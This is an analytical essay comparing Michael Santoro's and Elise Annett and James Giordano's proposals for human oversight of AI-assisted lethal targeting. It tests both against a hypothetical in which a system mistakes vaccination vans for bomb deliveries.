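Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, would move the most important human judgments away from the moment of attack. In "Designing Lethal Decisions," an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that a last-minute override is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because the operator has little time and is tired or afraid. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. A given van might carry explosives or a family, so soldiers have to judge from its movements and timing. He reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model.

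Santoro also responds to the objection that war is too novel for models. If a situation is so unusual that a system trained on extensive data can't handle it, he sees no reason to expect one exhausted person to do better. He argues that senior people should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and that the system should apply that balance consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision. Responsibility would extend to engineers, buyers and commanders, with negligence treated more severely than honest mistakes.

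Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University, worry that AI removes the friction that used to make people pause. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and want people to stay engaged throughout. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), requires human checks when an operation crosses defined thresholds, outputs people can inspect, and logs others can audit. Commanders would adjust the software's autonomy to the mission.

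The proposals overlap more than their wording suggests, but they disagree about whether a person should examine individual decisions during an operation. Santoro keeps people on watch with the power to step in, while Annett and Giordano accept that at high levels of autonomy, human judgment moves into design and policy. Neither proposal has had a trial.

An unforeseen case shows what each would depend on. Suppose a system looks for white vans that leave a certain village before dawn and stop briefly at several houses, because fighters have delivered explosives that way. One morning, a health agency begins a vaccination campaign with rented white vans that follow the same pattern, which the system's designers did not anticipate.

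Under Santoro's proposal, the system would correctly apply its rule to the first van, with terrible results. The operator could notice only a change in the pattern. If the system normally flagged two vans a day, it would flag six or more by chance on about one day in 60, so designers might sensibly set an alarm at six. By then, the system could have attacked five vans. Lowering the alarm to three would make it sound by chance on almost a third of ordinary days.

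SYNTHComm might do no better. Its designers also have to choose thresholds in advance, and a strike on one van with a single suspected fighter might not cross any of them. Its guidance on autonomy is also unclear in this case, because high-risk missions call for more human involvement while urgent ones can use more autonomy, and stopping a van that may be carrying a bomb toward a base is both high-risk and urgent.

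If SYNTHComm did require a check, the result would depend on what the officer knew. An officer who saw only the software's video and score would probably approve the strike. One who had heard about the vaccinations from a local doctor, or who could call someone in the village, would stop it. Santoro's argument doesn't apply to this second officer, because he rejects overrides by a person with "no more information than the system itself possesses." His reply about novelty also treats the person as competing with the software to make predictions. An officer who can't tell what is in the van may still notice that something is odd and ask for ten more minutes, although waiting could be fatal if the van carries a bomb.

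The case supports Santoro's argument for setting the balance between errors in advance, since tired officers in different units would set it differently. It also supports Annett and Giordano's argument for keeping a person close to individual strikes, provided that the person has a separate source of information and time to use it. The officer's discovery should also reach the people who control the rule. If the officer only rejects one van, a colleague on the next shift will face the same decision about the second van, perhaps without having heard from the doctor.
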